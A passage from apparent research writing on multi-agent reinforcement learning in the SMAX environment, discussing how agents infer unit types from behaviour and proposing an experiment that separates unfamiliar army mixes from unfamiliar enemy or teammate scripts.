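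Behaviour can also mislead an agent about a unit's type. A unit that stays behind the others might be a Stalker using its range, or a Zealot whose policy has failed in an unfamiliar mix. Its position alone doesn't distinguish the two, but if it hits an enemy from a distance of six, it can't be a Zealot. The ego agent should probably leave the unit where it is if it's a Stalker, but stop relying on it to hold the front if it's a Zealot.

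None of these studies varies type and behaviour independently. SMAX could support such an experiment, because it can generate random armies and researchers can change the enemy's script. Agents would train on some mixes and scripts, then be tested on a new mix alone, a new script alone, and both together. If the new mix alone lowered performance by 15 points and the new script alone lowered it by 10, a combined drop of 25 points would suggest two separate problems, while a drop of 40 would suggest that agents rely on familiar behaviour to cope with unfamiliar types.

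The same approach would work for teammates if scripts controlled them. For example, a friendly Stalker could charge like a Zealot. If the ego agent had trained beside Stalkers that keep their distance, any difficulty cooperating with this one would come from its behaviour, since its weapon, speed and health would be unchanged.
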